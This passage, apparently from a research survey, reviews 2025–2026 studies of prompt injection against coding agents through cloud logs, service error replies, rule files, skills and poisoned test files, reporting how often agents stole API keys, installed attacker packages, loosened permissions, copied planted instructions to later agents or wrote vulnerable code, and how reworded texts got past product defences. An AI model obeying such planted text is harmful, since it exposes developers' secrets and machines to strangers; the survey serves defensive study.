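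Figures on how often people use agents are more informative. JetBrains (2026) surveyed professional developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

The other two factors have little to do with who writes the code. An agent that sorts public bug reports writes no code but reads strangers' text on nearly every run, while an agent could write all of a small private program that uses no outside packages and read almost nothing from strangers. The chance that an agent obeys depends on the model, the wording of the attack and the safeguards around the agent. Researchers estimate this chance in experiments.

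### How much people still review

Human review can prevent only the harm that comes from the code an agent writes. If a planted instruction makes the agent add a back door, a reviewer can reject the change, but review can't stop the agent from sending an access key to a stranger, because that happens before anyone looks at the pull request.

AI has sped up writing code much more than checking and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of AI use. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many apparent non-users were using AI privately. Adopting completion tools and both local and remote agents was associated with 180% more commits, but only 50% more projects and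 30% more releases. For local agents such as Claude Code, the study found a 741% increase in lines of code and a 20% increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to later steps that still need people, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. Their model gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort in the next. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value this far below 1 means extra code is a poor substitute for missing review. The study was not an experiment, and it measures software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Growth in commits is probably a better guide to the number of agent runs than growth in releases. The number of runs matters for security because a theft can happen during a run whether or not the software ever ships.

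He and colleagues studied code review at their company, using 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. After allowing for company-wide trends, they attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use, but they treat even that as uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

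Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mainly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
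| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so about nine times as many went without a human reviewer. Pull requests with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. The rise therefore wasn't caused by reviewers skipping AI-written changes in particular.

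Developers who adopted AI didn't have a larger share of their changes reversed, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work. These quality measures are weak evidence about security, because a developer reverses a change only after noticing a problem, and an attacker would design a back door to go unnoticed.

The company is also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories. Across more than 500 organisations, DX (2026) found that the median number of pull requests per engineer rose 37% over four quarters, from 1.42 to 1.94 a week. But the strain on reviewers is more widespread. Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions after firms adopted agents. So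 reviewers at many firms were still catching problems, but reviewing took them more time.

Open-source projects vary widely in how often someone other than the author reviews code written with AI. In the repositories of AI organisations, *Comprehension Audits* found that another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for those with AI traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the study weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. But in the projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

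Automated review fills some of these gaps. Anthropic estimates that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But where strangers can submit changes, each automated review is also another occasion when an AI reads text that an attacker may have written.

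## Experiments with logs, error messages and test output

In these experiments, researchers plant an instruction where an agent will read it, then record what the agent tries to do. Two studies from 2026 did this with text that an agent reads while diagnosing a fault. One planted commands in cloud logs, and the other planted them in responses from a service the agent was testing.

### Planted commands in cloud logs

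Many companies run their software on rented servers and collect the messages it prints in a cloud log. Some now have an agent read that log after a failure and repair the fault. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested how often such an agent runs a command that a stranger placed in the log. The stranger needs no special access, because programs often record the input that caused an error, such as a customer's order.

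Shah wrote 42 texts and stored them in Amazon's cloud among realistic lines. The texts imitated application logs, error reports, build output, records of account activity, and logs from Lambda, Amazon's service for running short pieces of code. Thirty-two contained a planted command, such as one to widen an account's permissions, send data to an outside address, or download and run a program. The other ten were harmless controls. Only six of the 32 attacks were in build output, and Shah gives no separate result for them, so this is evidence more about operational logs in general than about build logs.

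Eight models read every text five times under each of three system prompts, for 160 attack runs per model under each prompt. The fix prompt described a debugging assistant that can run commands to investigate and fix problems. The report-only prompt added that the agent should not execute any fixes. The always-fix prompt told the agent to carry out any fix it identified. The harness recorded the agent's commands without executing them.

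Shah measures two rates. The hijack rate is the share of runs in which the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The influence rate is the share of runs with any dangerous command. Suppose a log reports a permission error and contains a planted command that makes the account an administrator. An agent that runs this exact command counts as hijacked, while one that ignores it but writes its own command to widen the account's permissions counts only as influenced.

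| Model | Hijack rate, fix prompt (95% interval) | Influence rate, fix prompt | Dangerous commands on harmless controls, fix prompt | Hijack rate, report-only prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2) | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7) | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4) | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9–41.0) | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
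| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4–22.2) | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3–17.9) | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2) | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% (0–2.3) | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The intervals are too narrow for predicting how a model would respond to a new attack text. They are calculated as if the 160 runs were independent, but the runs are five repetitions of 32 texts, and a model often responds to the same text in the same way. GPT-4o, for example, obeyed one text in all five runs and another in none. If we count each text once, Claude Sonnet 4.6's result of 0 out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

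The hijack rate also excludes some cases in which agents followed planted commands, because it counts only word-for-word matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one text as suspicious, removed the outside address from the planted command, and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system. The harness also ended each run at the first dangerous command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dangerous command of its own in 31 of its 160 runs, so it is unknown whether it would have gone on to run the planted one.

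The controls were ordinary errors and reports of resolved incidents, including the repair steps. They help separate the effect of the attack from a model's usual tendency to run dangerous commands. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the control runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%, slightly more often than in its attack runs, so its influence rate is not evidence that the planted texts made it more dangerous overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran no dangerous commands on the controls, so the attack texts probably did change its behaviour, unless they described faults that called for riskier repairs. The "dangerous" label is also rough, because a program assigned it by searching for patterns such as any change to permissions, and Shah did not validate those patterns.

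Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected an injection in 115 of its 160 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 128, but both executed dangerous commands in some runs. Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are distinct abilities. The totals don't quite prove this for the Claude models, because each model's runs with a detection and runs with a dangerous command add up to fewer than 160, so perhaps no run contained both. Gemini's edited command is better evidence, because Gemini noticed the attack and acted on it in the same run.

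Telling the agent only to report brought the hijack rate below 2% for every model except Llama, and no model ran a dangerous command on the controls. This is an easy precaution for a developer who wants a diagnosis, but it doesn't help one who wants the agent to fix a failing test. On the six texts that would have run an attacker's code, switching from the fix prompt to the always-fix prompt raised the number of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 22 to 28 out of 30 runs, but lowered it on Llama from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model ran the attacker's code from these texts under any prompt.

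An attack's success also depends on its wording. Models that caught open attempts to override their instructions still followed texts that resembled a company's own repair notes. The cloud providers' filters missed nearly all of both kinds.

### Reporting a fault and ordering an action

Devstral's stated reason for running one of the planted commands was that "The resolution is documented in the logs". A log is a reasonable place to look for what went wrong, but whoever wrote that line had no right to decide what the agent should do about it.

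Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, center their study on the distinction between diagnostic authority and action authority. A component of a software project, such as a service, a test harness or a CI job, has the authority to report its own state but not to act on the files, passwords or shell of the person who reads the report.

Suppose one team in the online shop from the earlier example runs a price service, and another writes the checkout page, which calls the service. The price team may change its own service but not files on the checkout team's machines. If the checkout team's agent follows every recommendation in the service's replies, anyone who controls the service can use the agent to change those files.

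| Reply from the price service | What the checkout team's agent might do | Is this within the price team's authority? |
|---|---|---|
| The discounted price is 17.991 | Look for a missing rounding step | Yes, the reply reports the service's own result |
| The request has no currency field | Add the field to the checkout code | The report is, but the checkout team decides how to change its code |
| The caller must install a certain package | Install software on the developer's machine | No, though honest replies often contain such advice |
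| The caller must send its access key to an address | Read a secret and send it out | No |

Advice to install a package is hard to handle because an agent has to follow some of it to do many ordinary jobs, but an agent that always followed it would install any package an attacker named. To tell legitimate advice from an attack, the agent has to know who sent the reply and what the developer has allowed, and it can't determine either from the reply's text alone.

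A filter that blocks commands and allows statements would also miss some attacks. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes attacks on agents that diagnose faults in running software. The attack texts gave a false cause for a fault and a matching remedy, such as returning a program to an older version with a known security hole. Agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adopted the attacker's remedy in 90% of 180 trials. The team also took the setup that had been easiest to attack and tried ten standard injection phrasings, which openly try to replace the agent's task instead of seeming to help with it. None of them worked, and in about half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious.

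In that experiment, an attack succeeded if the agent submitted the attacker's remedy as its solution, which a person might still reject. But a false diagnosis can do damage even if the agent can't run anything, and a report-only prompt doesn't prevent that damage. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies models that only summarise and label security logs for human analysts, and warns that a corrupted summary can delay the response to a break-in.

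The discount example showed why an agent can't just ignore error messages. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which analysed the step-by-step records of command-line coding agents, also supports this. About 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. The agents had responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. Easier tasks may also produce clearer errors, which could explain some of this difference, but reading the errors very likely helps.

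Agent developers also deliberately put instructions in error messages. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends that when an edit fails, the harness should tell the agent to reread the file and retry with the current content, because "try again" alone is much less useful. These messages reach the model alongside text written by strangers, so a model that learns to follow recovery advice from its own harness may also follow similar advice from other sources.

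Error messages written in good faith for developers can cause problems when an agent reads them. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers, 209 of them about credentials, permissions or rate limits. The next steps in these messages are correct for a developer. The most capable agents were hurt most, possibly because better models follow instructions more faithfully, including instructions that don't suit an agent.

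### The same text in three places

Fu and colleagues ran an experiment to find out whether the position of a text matters when its wording stays the same. They chose three harmful actions: collecting the list of accounts on the developer's machine, stealing an API key (a password that a program uses to call a service), and loosening the permissions of a file. For each action they wrote one text and delivered it in three ways, identical down to the last character:

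- in a debugging document that was already in the project when the agent started;
- in a log about the current failure, which the agent's own actions hadn't triggered;
- in the reply that the attacker's service returned when the agent called it.

The task, the state of the project, the harness and the test for success stayed the same. The task told the agent to inspect the document, log or reply, so that it read the planted text in every run. Each combination of action, position and model had 15 runs, and each cell in this table summarises 45 runs.

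| Position of the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 8.9% (4 runs) | 2.2% (1 run) |
| Log | 35.6% (16 runs) | 57.8% (26 runs) |
| Reply to the agent's call | 93.3% (42 runs) | 97.8% (44 runs) |

Attempts to steal the API key followed the same order. They never succeeded from the document. They succeeded from the log in 20.0% of runs with GPT-5.4-mini and 66.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from the reply in 93.3% of runs with each model.

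Chance can't explain differences this large. One possible reason is that the models give more weight to feedback on something they have just done. The attack texts may also suit a reply better than a document. Those that Fu and colleagues print describe a failure that has just happened and a step needed to get past it, which makes sense in an error message but would look odd in a document written beforehand. Text written for a document might work better in one. A live service can also repeat its message each time the agent retries, and Fu and colleagues don't report limiting the reply to one delivery.

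The gap between a document and a reply may be even wider in ordinary use than in the experiment, where the researchers made sure the agent read all three. An agent at work always receives the reply to its own call but may never open a particular document.

Models don't always follow instructions in a tool's output. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) also put identical malicious text in different places, using ten open-weight models (ones that anyone can download). In the five models whose makers had trained them to work with tools, the text succeeded in 53.3% of cases when it was in a tool's description, but only 6.7% when it was in the tool's output. Fu and colleagues' replies may have worked so much better because they presented the harmful action as the way to get past the failure the agent had to fix. The two studies also used different models, tasks and harnesses,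 so they don't settle which of these differences matters most.

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System* that Claude Code resisted malicious instructions that appeared only in a tool's description, but that attacks using both the description and the tool's replies could make it run an attacker's code.

### Ten harmful actions from one compromised service

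For the main experiment, Fu and colleagues built a small to-do list application in four programming languages. They asked an agent to repair a failing test of the connection between the application and its backend, the service that stores and checks the list. The attacker controlled only the backend, which responded normally until the agent made a particular request, then returned an error containing the planted text.

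The experiment tested ten harmful actions on five models, with 15 runs for each combination of action, model and programming language. The agents carried out the harmful action in 2,845 of the 3,000 runs, or 94.8%. This rate barely varied by language. By model, it ranged from 86.3% with GPT-5.4-mini to 99.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it was 95.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The tests for success were strict. A theft, for example, counted only if the exact invented key reached the researchers' stand-in for an attacker's server; describing the command wasn't enough. But the average weights all harms equally, so revealing the machine's network address counts as much as sending away a private key for logging in to servers. Agents revealed the address in every run and sent the private key in 98.0%, so combining the two doesn't raise the overall result by much. The least successful action, at 80.3%,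 was adding the attacker's login key to the machine's list of accepted keys.

One of the ten attacks ran up token costs instead of stealing anything. A message from the backend kept the agent rebuilding and retesting for a hundred rounds, although the real fault was elsewhere. A normal run of the task used about 6,000 tokens on average, while a successful attack used 12 million. The harness had no limit on the number of steps, and adding one would have reduced the cost.

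A live service can also choose each message based on what the agent has already done. In a follow-up experiment, a backend that did this moved from the machine's network details to its internal network and then to its credentials. Three models completed all three stages in every one of 15 trials. In another experiment, an agent that had obeyed the backend wrote the instruction into a new test file, and a fresh agent that read the file obeyed the instruction and copied it again. The chain reached the planned five agents with all three models. A general warning in the system prompt did little to stop the ten main attacks. A strict list of forbidden actions stopped most of them but also blocked much legitimate work.

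### Codex and Claude Code

The main experiment used mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness. Fu and colleagues repeated the Python part with two finished products in their default settings, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both could run the relevant commands without a person's approval. Success fell from 84.7% to 61.3% with Codex and from 98.0% to 58.7% with Claude Code, across 150 runs each.

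Results differed sharply between actions, which the averages don't show. The team tested a second wording, with less explicit commands, for the three actions that the products resisted best.

| Harmful action | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the machine's network address | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the records of the agent's runs | 100% | 100% |
| Install the attacker's package | 93.3% | 100% |
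| Send out a login key | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Send out an API key | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| Collect network settings | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Repeat the repair a hundred times | 46.7% | 80.0% |
| Collect the list of accounts | 13.3%; reworded, 73.3% | 0%; reworded, 40.0% |
| Loosen file permissions | 0%; reworded, 46.7% | 0%; reworded, 40.0% |
| Add the attacker's login key | 0%; reworded, 33.3% | 0%; reworded, 40.0% |

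If the reworded texts replaced the originals, the average attack success rates would be about 75% for Codex and 71% for Claude Code. Part of the products' resistance was therefore a reaction to particular words, and an attacker who can try several versions should expect to succeed more often than the headline figures indicate. The products still made a real difference, since even the reworded attacks succeeded less often than the originals mostly did in the research harness.

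### How far the results carry over to real use

CARI assumes that the attacker already controls a component the agent calls. A dishonest colleague or someone who has broken into a supplier's service could do this, but an ordinary stranger couldn't. LogJack requires only that the attacker's input reaches a log, though Shah placed the texts in the logs directly and didn't test whether an attacker could get them there.

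Pasquini and colleagues tested this on three realistic applications. Acting as an outsider without privileged access, they caused errors until their text appeared in the records. In a test social network, 120 requests left 29 records containing the text. A hotel booking application was harder to attack because its records kept only the addresses of requests, in an encoding that garbled the planted words, but the attack still succeeded in 82% of trials. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Tenet demonstrated a related technique against agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, as reported in SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*.

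The risk also depends on where the compromised component runs. If a test harness or package runs on the developer's own machine, an attacker doesn't need to persuade the agent, because the malicious code can do the damage as soon as the agent starts the tests. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, hid secret-stealing code in real repositories and gave Codex various jobs there. With GPT-5.4, the theft succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the job was to run the tests and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. The newer GPT-5.5 was about as exposed. A planted message adds the most danger when the component runs somewhere else, or when the agent has access that the component lacks.

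In both LogJack and CARI, the agent had tools that accept any command. Shah notes that a production agent may have far fewer tools, which would make the LogJack figures an upper limit on the damage. This caveat applies more to specialised agents that can only read logs than to coding agents on a developer's machine, which usually have a shell.

The length of a log may greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. In an undated test, Emerging Evaluations Project's blog post *The blind sentinel* asked models to summarise batches of log entries. One poisoned entry among ten led to a successful attack in 60.4% of runs, but repeated poisoned entries in a batch of 100 succeeded in only 1.2%, even though they reached the model every time. This is weak evidence because it comes from a blog post and the task wasn't coding. But a build can easily print hundreds of lines, and an instruction planted in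 the middle of them may succeed much less often than one in a short error reply.

One person wrote all the attack texts in LogJack, and a single team wrote those in CARI. Different texts can produce very different rates of obedience, even with the same product. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), researchers placed instructions in material such as emails, files and web pages. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the combination that Fu and colleagues tested, obeyed them in 16.7% of 30 cases, and Codex with GPT-5.4 obeyed in 23.3%. The sample is small, and Claude Code completed the user's own task in only 36.7% of cases, so it may have avoided some attacks because it got little done. Still, the gap between 16.7% and 58.7% is a good reason not to quote either number as the chance that Claude Code obeys planted instructions.

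### Newer models

Shah ran the LogJack tests in April 2026. CARI appeared in October, but it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was then about a year old, and small or inexpensive models from other companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed text in a passive log in 57.8% of Fu and colleagues' runs, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, never ran the planted command in Shah's tests. The newer model may not explain the whole improvement, because the attack texts were different and Shah counted only exact copies of the planted command.

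Neither experiment appears to have a published replication with models released since mid-2026. LogJack would be fairly easy to repeat because Shah has published the texts and the harness.

The closest available test, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), replayed 43 real attempts to hide instructions for agents in text on GitHub. It used five current models and simulated tools. Four models never complied. The fifth, gpt-5.6-luna, carried out all or part of the attack in 8 cases (19%). It was the smallest and fastest of the five, which makes it the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue.

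Each model gave only one response per attack, so the study judged longer attacks by their first step. None of the replays reproduced the situation in CARI, where the agent calls a service that fails and returns a false remedy. The older agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested recognized every standard injection but still accepted most false diagnoses, so a newer model's refusals on GitHub don't show how it would respond to a plausible error message.

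## Experiments with repository files and standing instructions

Repository files are in place before an agent starts a job, whereas logs and error messages reach it partway through. The agent loads some repository files as guidance, including project instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or Cursor's rule files, and skills, which are folders of instructions for one kind of job. It reads others, such as READMEs, source comments and configuration files, for information when the job calls for them. Planted text in documents that the agent merely read rarely worked in CARI, but guidance files are a harder case because the agent is supposed to follow them.

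### Commands in a rule file

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large experiment with guidance files. The researchers built AIShellJack, a program that plants an instruction in a rule file, opens a code editor, gives the editor's agent an ordinary task and records the commands it runs. The attacker in this scenario has no access to the developer's machine and only has to publish a rule file that the developer copies into a project.

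The team took five popular rule files from a public collection and paired each with a real project. The job was to refactor the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does) according to the rules. The 314 attack texts covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, from listing a machine's settings to creating new user accounts. Both editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, ran commands without asking for approval. These are the results for one of the five projects, written in TypeScript:

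| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Chosen by Cursor ("Auto") | 83.4% |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot 1.102 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot 1.102 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Cursor's Auto mode followed the instructions 66.9% to 84.1% of the time across the five projects. The editor mattered at least as much as the model, since Gemini followed the instructions nearly twice as often in Cursor as in Copilot.

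Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that partly matched the planted one, so these rates don't measure the chance that an attacker steals something. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and agreed with the automated scoring in 99.1% of them, but about a tenth of the successful attacks had not fully carried out the intended action. The average also counts a harmless-looking command the same as a theft. In Auto mode, texts meant to make the agent look around the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time, while the nine meant to make it send data out succeeded 55.6% of the time.

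The team retried 20 of the texts with different framing. Versions that presented the command as a compulsory first step worked in 15 to 19 of the 20 cases, while versions without that framing worked in none or one. The attacks worked in 15 to 19 of the 20 cases whether or not the developer's request mentioned the rule file, presumably because the editor loads the file anyway.

Turning off automatic approval would not have stopped all of these attacks. In a further test, the planted text contained an instruction to write the harmful command into one of the project's source files, and the agent did so in 277 of 314 cases (88.2%). A developer who later starts the program also runs the command, and no approval prompt appears because starting one's own program is routine.

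### Skills and newer models

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated AIShellJack with current models. A follow-up article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), restates the 2025 rates. Newer experiments have mostly tested skills instead.

A skill might explain how to make slides or use a payment service, and it can include scripts. The harness first shows the agent only the skill's name, location and a short description, and the agent opens the full instructions when it judges them relevant. Developers usually install skills that other people wrote. According to Liu and colleagues, anyone with a text file and a week-old GitHub account can publish a skill without a security review. They cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4%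 of 3,984 public skills.

In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 23 skills and tested agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI on 202 combinations of an instruction and a task. The highest attack success rate was 80%. Some instructions were plainly harmful, such as one to encrypt the user's files and delete the originals. With most models, more than half of the plainly harmful instructions worked in at least one of five attempts that varied the skill, the task and the instruction's position.

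Other instructions were harmful only in some contexts. For example, backing up every edited document to a particular server is sensible if the company owns the server, but it could be data theft if a stranger does. Schmotz and colleagues therefore added a policy to the system prompt that either approved or forbade such transfers, and counted a transfer as a clear failure only when the policy forbade it.

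Training a model to ignore instructions in tool output, a common protection, fails for skills. The training assumes that tool output should contain only data, so any instruction in it is suspect. But a skill consists entirely of instructions, and the agent has to work out which of them the user would object to, which it often can't do from the text alone.

Resisting attacks in one setting also doesn't mean a model will resist them in another. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that all 140 attempts to mislead models through web pages in a browser failed, but hand-written skill files could make the same models do harm. These tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a simulated shell, with a request as ordinary as committing and pushing recent changes. How well the attack is crafted matters here too. In *SkillJect* (2026), plainly worded instructions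 failed with every model on one agent platform, while automatically refined ones still worked.

### Poisoned tests and build files

The secret-stealing code in *Beyond the Payload*, mentioned above, sat in files that run when the agent builds or tests the project, so the attack didn't depend on persuading the agent of anything. The study mainly examined how the developer's choices affect the risk when the attack stays the same.

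Zhu and colleagues poisoned 20 repositories, including the widely used projects React and axios. They then varied the job, the wording of the request, and the skills and rules installed, for a total of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4. Each row of this table summarises about 480 runs:

| Job | Secret stolen | Agent warned the user | Job done and nothing stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
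| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |

Zhu and colleagues say the rates for different jobs differ by up to 4.5-fold, but their rates for running tests and fixing a bug differ by a factor of 5.3. The poison was in a test file for both jobs, so its location doesn't explain the gap. An agent fixing a bug often runs only the few tests related to that bug and never runs the poisoned one.

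Agents that ran the tests rarely warned anyone. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is because an agent asked to run tests treats the test files as tools to use, while an agent asked to install a project treats its build files as something to inspect. In one pair of runs on axios, the agent installing the project noticed a suspicious command in a configuration file and warned about it before running it. The agent running the tests read the poisoned file, ran it, and kept fixing and rerunning tests without comment.

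The averages fit this explanation. In the runs without extra skills or rules, agents that had opened the poisoned file warned the user in 35.7% of cases when installing and 11.3% when testing. But the poisoned file was a build file in the installation runs and a test file in the testing runs, and an odd command may stand out more in a short build file.

The theft doesn't require the agent to read the file either. The published rates imply that the secret was stolen in about 27% of the test runs in which the agent never opened the poisoned file, and in about half of the installations made without opening it. These groups are small (roughly 44 and 22 runs), but they show why a more suspicious model is only a partial solution, since it can't reject code it hasn't read.

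The wording of the request had a much smaller effect. The team collected 635 real requests from screenshots on social media, sorted them into styles, and rewrote the four jobs in three of these styles. Theft rates ranged from 20.5% for very short, vague requests to 26.5% for hurried ones full of typos, compared with 25.8% for the original wording. Only the reduction for short requests was statistically significant.

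The paper explains that reduction in two contradictory ways, first that a vague request makes the agent explore more and find the poison, and later that it makes the agent do less. The second explanation is more convincing because, in the example given, the agent with the short request took 37 steps instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the poisoned tests. Agents with short requests also completed fewer jobs (54.7% against 62.3%), so developers would not want to gain safety this way.

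Standing instructions about security affected the agent's warnings more than the theft rate. When the team added security rules to a set of ordinary skills, the agent warned the user in 14.8% of runs, up from 10.1%. The warnings often came after the code had already run. The theft rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. With no skills or rules, it was 22.6%.

The choice of product mattered far more than the wording or the standing instructions. When the agents were asked to run the tests and had no extra skills or rules, Codex leaked the secret in 44.7% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 41.9% with GPT-5.5. OpenCode, an open-source agent, leaked it in 13.1% of runs with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code leaked it in 12.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study doesn't establish why Codex leaked the secret so much more often than OpenCode with the same model.

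### Instructions to leave out the checks

Most of these attacks do their damage while the agent is running, but an attacker can also target the code the agent writes. For example, a program might have room for a 64-character name and copy in whatever a customer types without checking the length. It works for every name in the tests, but a longer name overwrites other parts of the program's memory, which an attacker may be able to use to take control.

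A planted command harms the developer at once and usually leaves a trace in the session record, whereas a planted weakness does no harm until the software ships, when it exposes everyone who uses it. The project's tests will probably miss the weakness, because they mostly check what the program does with normal input. The share of code written by AI is only a loose guide to the risk from commands, but it directly affects the risk from weaknesses, which can appear in more places when agents write more of the code.

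In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested whether a malicious project instruction file makes agents write vulnerable code. Their files presented defensive checks as bad engineering, on the grounds that internal code should trust whatever the rest of the program passes to it, and never mentioned security or attacks. For each of 12 classes of weakness, the team wrote one version that recommended leaving out the checks and a longer one that insisted on it.

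The agents were Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode running either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each had to fill in missing code in 36 tasks from real C and C++ projects, once without an instruction file and once with each version of the file. The researchers counted the result as secure if it compiled and an input known to crash the original program no longer triggered the fault. They also ran the developers' tests to check whether the code worked.

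With the malicious files, the share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. Chance could account for each of these changes, as it could for any change of fewer than six tasks, or about 17 points for an agent with all 36 results. The share of results that passed the developers' tests stayed between 80% and 92%.

A single agent's results can't rule out a moderate effect, but combining the agents' results gives 204 comparisons of the same task with and without a malicious file. In 15 comparisons, only the result without the file was secure, and in another 15, only the result with it was. By a rough calculation, the average effect is within about five percentage points of zero in either direction. The true margin is somewhat wider because each result without a file counts in two comparisons. A large average effect is therefore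 unlikely for these files and agents, but a small one is possible, as is a larger one for a particular weakness or model.

The files did reach the agents. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer. In one task it wrote, "As the project's CLAUDE.md asks, I added no extra null or bounds checks", and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. That code was vulnerable, while the code from the run without the file was not.

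The two OpenCode agents mentioned the file mostly in their reasoning, which a developer may never read. They called it an attack in 18 sessions but told the developer about the file in only four of them. Recognising the attack didn't reliably prevent vulnerable code. DeepSeek described one file as an adversarial instruction, decided to ignore it, and still wrote vulnerable code for a task it had completed securely without the file. With one run per task, that could be chance, since models also write vulnerable code without being told to.

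### Vulnerable code without an attacker

How often they do so depends heavily on the task. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. They removed the vulnerable code and asked an agent to write a replacement from a description of what the code should do, which didn't mention security. The three tasks for each vulnerability were to write the missing function, the whole file, and a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack still succeeded.

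The six agents, each built on a leading model of 2026, wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 did best. The published figures imply that about 72% of the working programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol were vulnerable. The best agent in an earlier test, SecureVibeBench, had a similar result, writing correct and secure code in 23.8% of 105 C and C++ tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research in this area.

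Every task in these tests comes from a place where real software once had a security hole, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases. Most code, like the function that computes a discount, has far less room for such a mistake, so the results don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. They also don't show that agents are worse than people, since the project's original code had the hole in every task.

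The agents were best at avoiding weaknesses that careful programming prevents anyway. Across all six, 34.3% of results worked and were secure when the danger was a memory fault, such as the missing length check, but only 0.7% when the danger was revealing too much information. Nothing in the code shows which facts about a customer a reply may include, so the agent would have to think about who will use the software and how someone might abuse it.

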